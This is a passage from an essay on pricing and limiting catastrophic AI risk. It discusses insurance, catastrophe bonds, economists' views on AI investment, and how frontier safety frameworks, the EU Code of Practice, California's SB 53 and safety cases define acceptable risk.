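Insurers have reason to estimate risks carefully because their own money is at stake, but they can also decline to cover a risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to build a stronger insurance market. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It treats catastrophic risks separately. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

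Catastrophe bonds could spread such losses among investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors put up money as collateral and an AI developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the collateral pays for the damage.

The price of such a bond would help estimate q. If investors stood to lose everything in a catastrophe and accepted 3% a year more interest than on a safe bond, they would presumably put the probability of a catastrophe at no more than about 3% a year. However, the bond covers only events that fit the definition, and only up to the value of the collateral. Its price would be least informative about extinction, because investors would have little reason to demand extra interest for losing money in an event they expected to kill them.

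Economists who discuss AI risk often mean losses smaller than extinction. In *AI Risks*, a September 2026 column for the Clark Center Forum at the University of Chicago's business school, Duncan Weldon sets extinction aside and discusses overvalued shares and the concentration of investment in AI. He cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028.

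The centre also asked finance experts whether so much investment in one industry puts the wider economy at risk. According to the Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, Steve Kaplan thought it probably does, but that the expected benefits made the risk well worth taking. John Cochrane disagreed because he considers wars and financial crises, which hit many industries at once, more dangerous. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists in a later survey considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession.

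An economy can recover from a recession, so none of these answers helps much in estimating U or q for an irreversible catastrophe. However, some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* named existential risk among the extreme outcomes that could affect growth if AI advances rapidly.

### How developers and regulators set limits

Rules for advanced AI rarely set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, comes closest. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of several large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, either in numbers or in words such as "unlikely". They must also define their own risk levels in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

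The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on critical capability levels, which describe the capabilities a model would need to pose a severe risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size.

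| Rule | Loss figure | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Company's own estimate, in words or numbers | No fixed figure |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | None |
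| US airliner certification | None | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |

The loss figures for AI set a minimum size for the harms that count, whereas Weitzman's argument requires a maximum loss. Under OpenAI's definition, a harm of $500 billion and the death of everyone are both severe. If one unit is $1 billion, the launch organisation would be allowed a q of about 1 in 73 for the first harm but only 1 in 11.6 million for the second.

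Developers can test for capability levels before release without estimating a probability. But whether a model that could help with a cyberattack is safe to release also depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards work and how much damage an attack would do.

A safety case can cover those further steps. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026 and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A safety case can include a probability or a loss figure but doesn't have to.

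Like the collider reports, a safety case may contain a flaw its authors can't see. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that one team assess the risk while a second tries to show that the danger is real. If the safety case also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, the organisation can compare those predictions with what has happened. If it predicted one minor failure in 1,000 trials and ten occurred, the organisation would have good reason to doubt the safety case's estimate of the probability of catastrophe as well.
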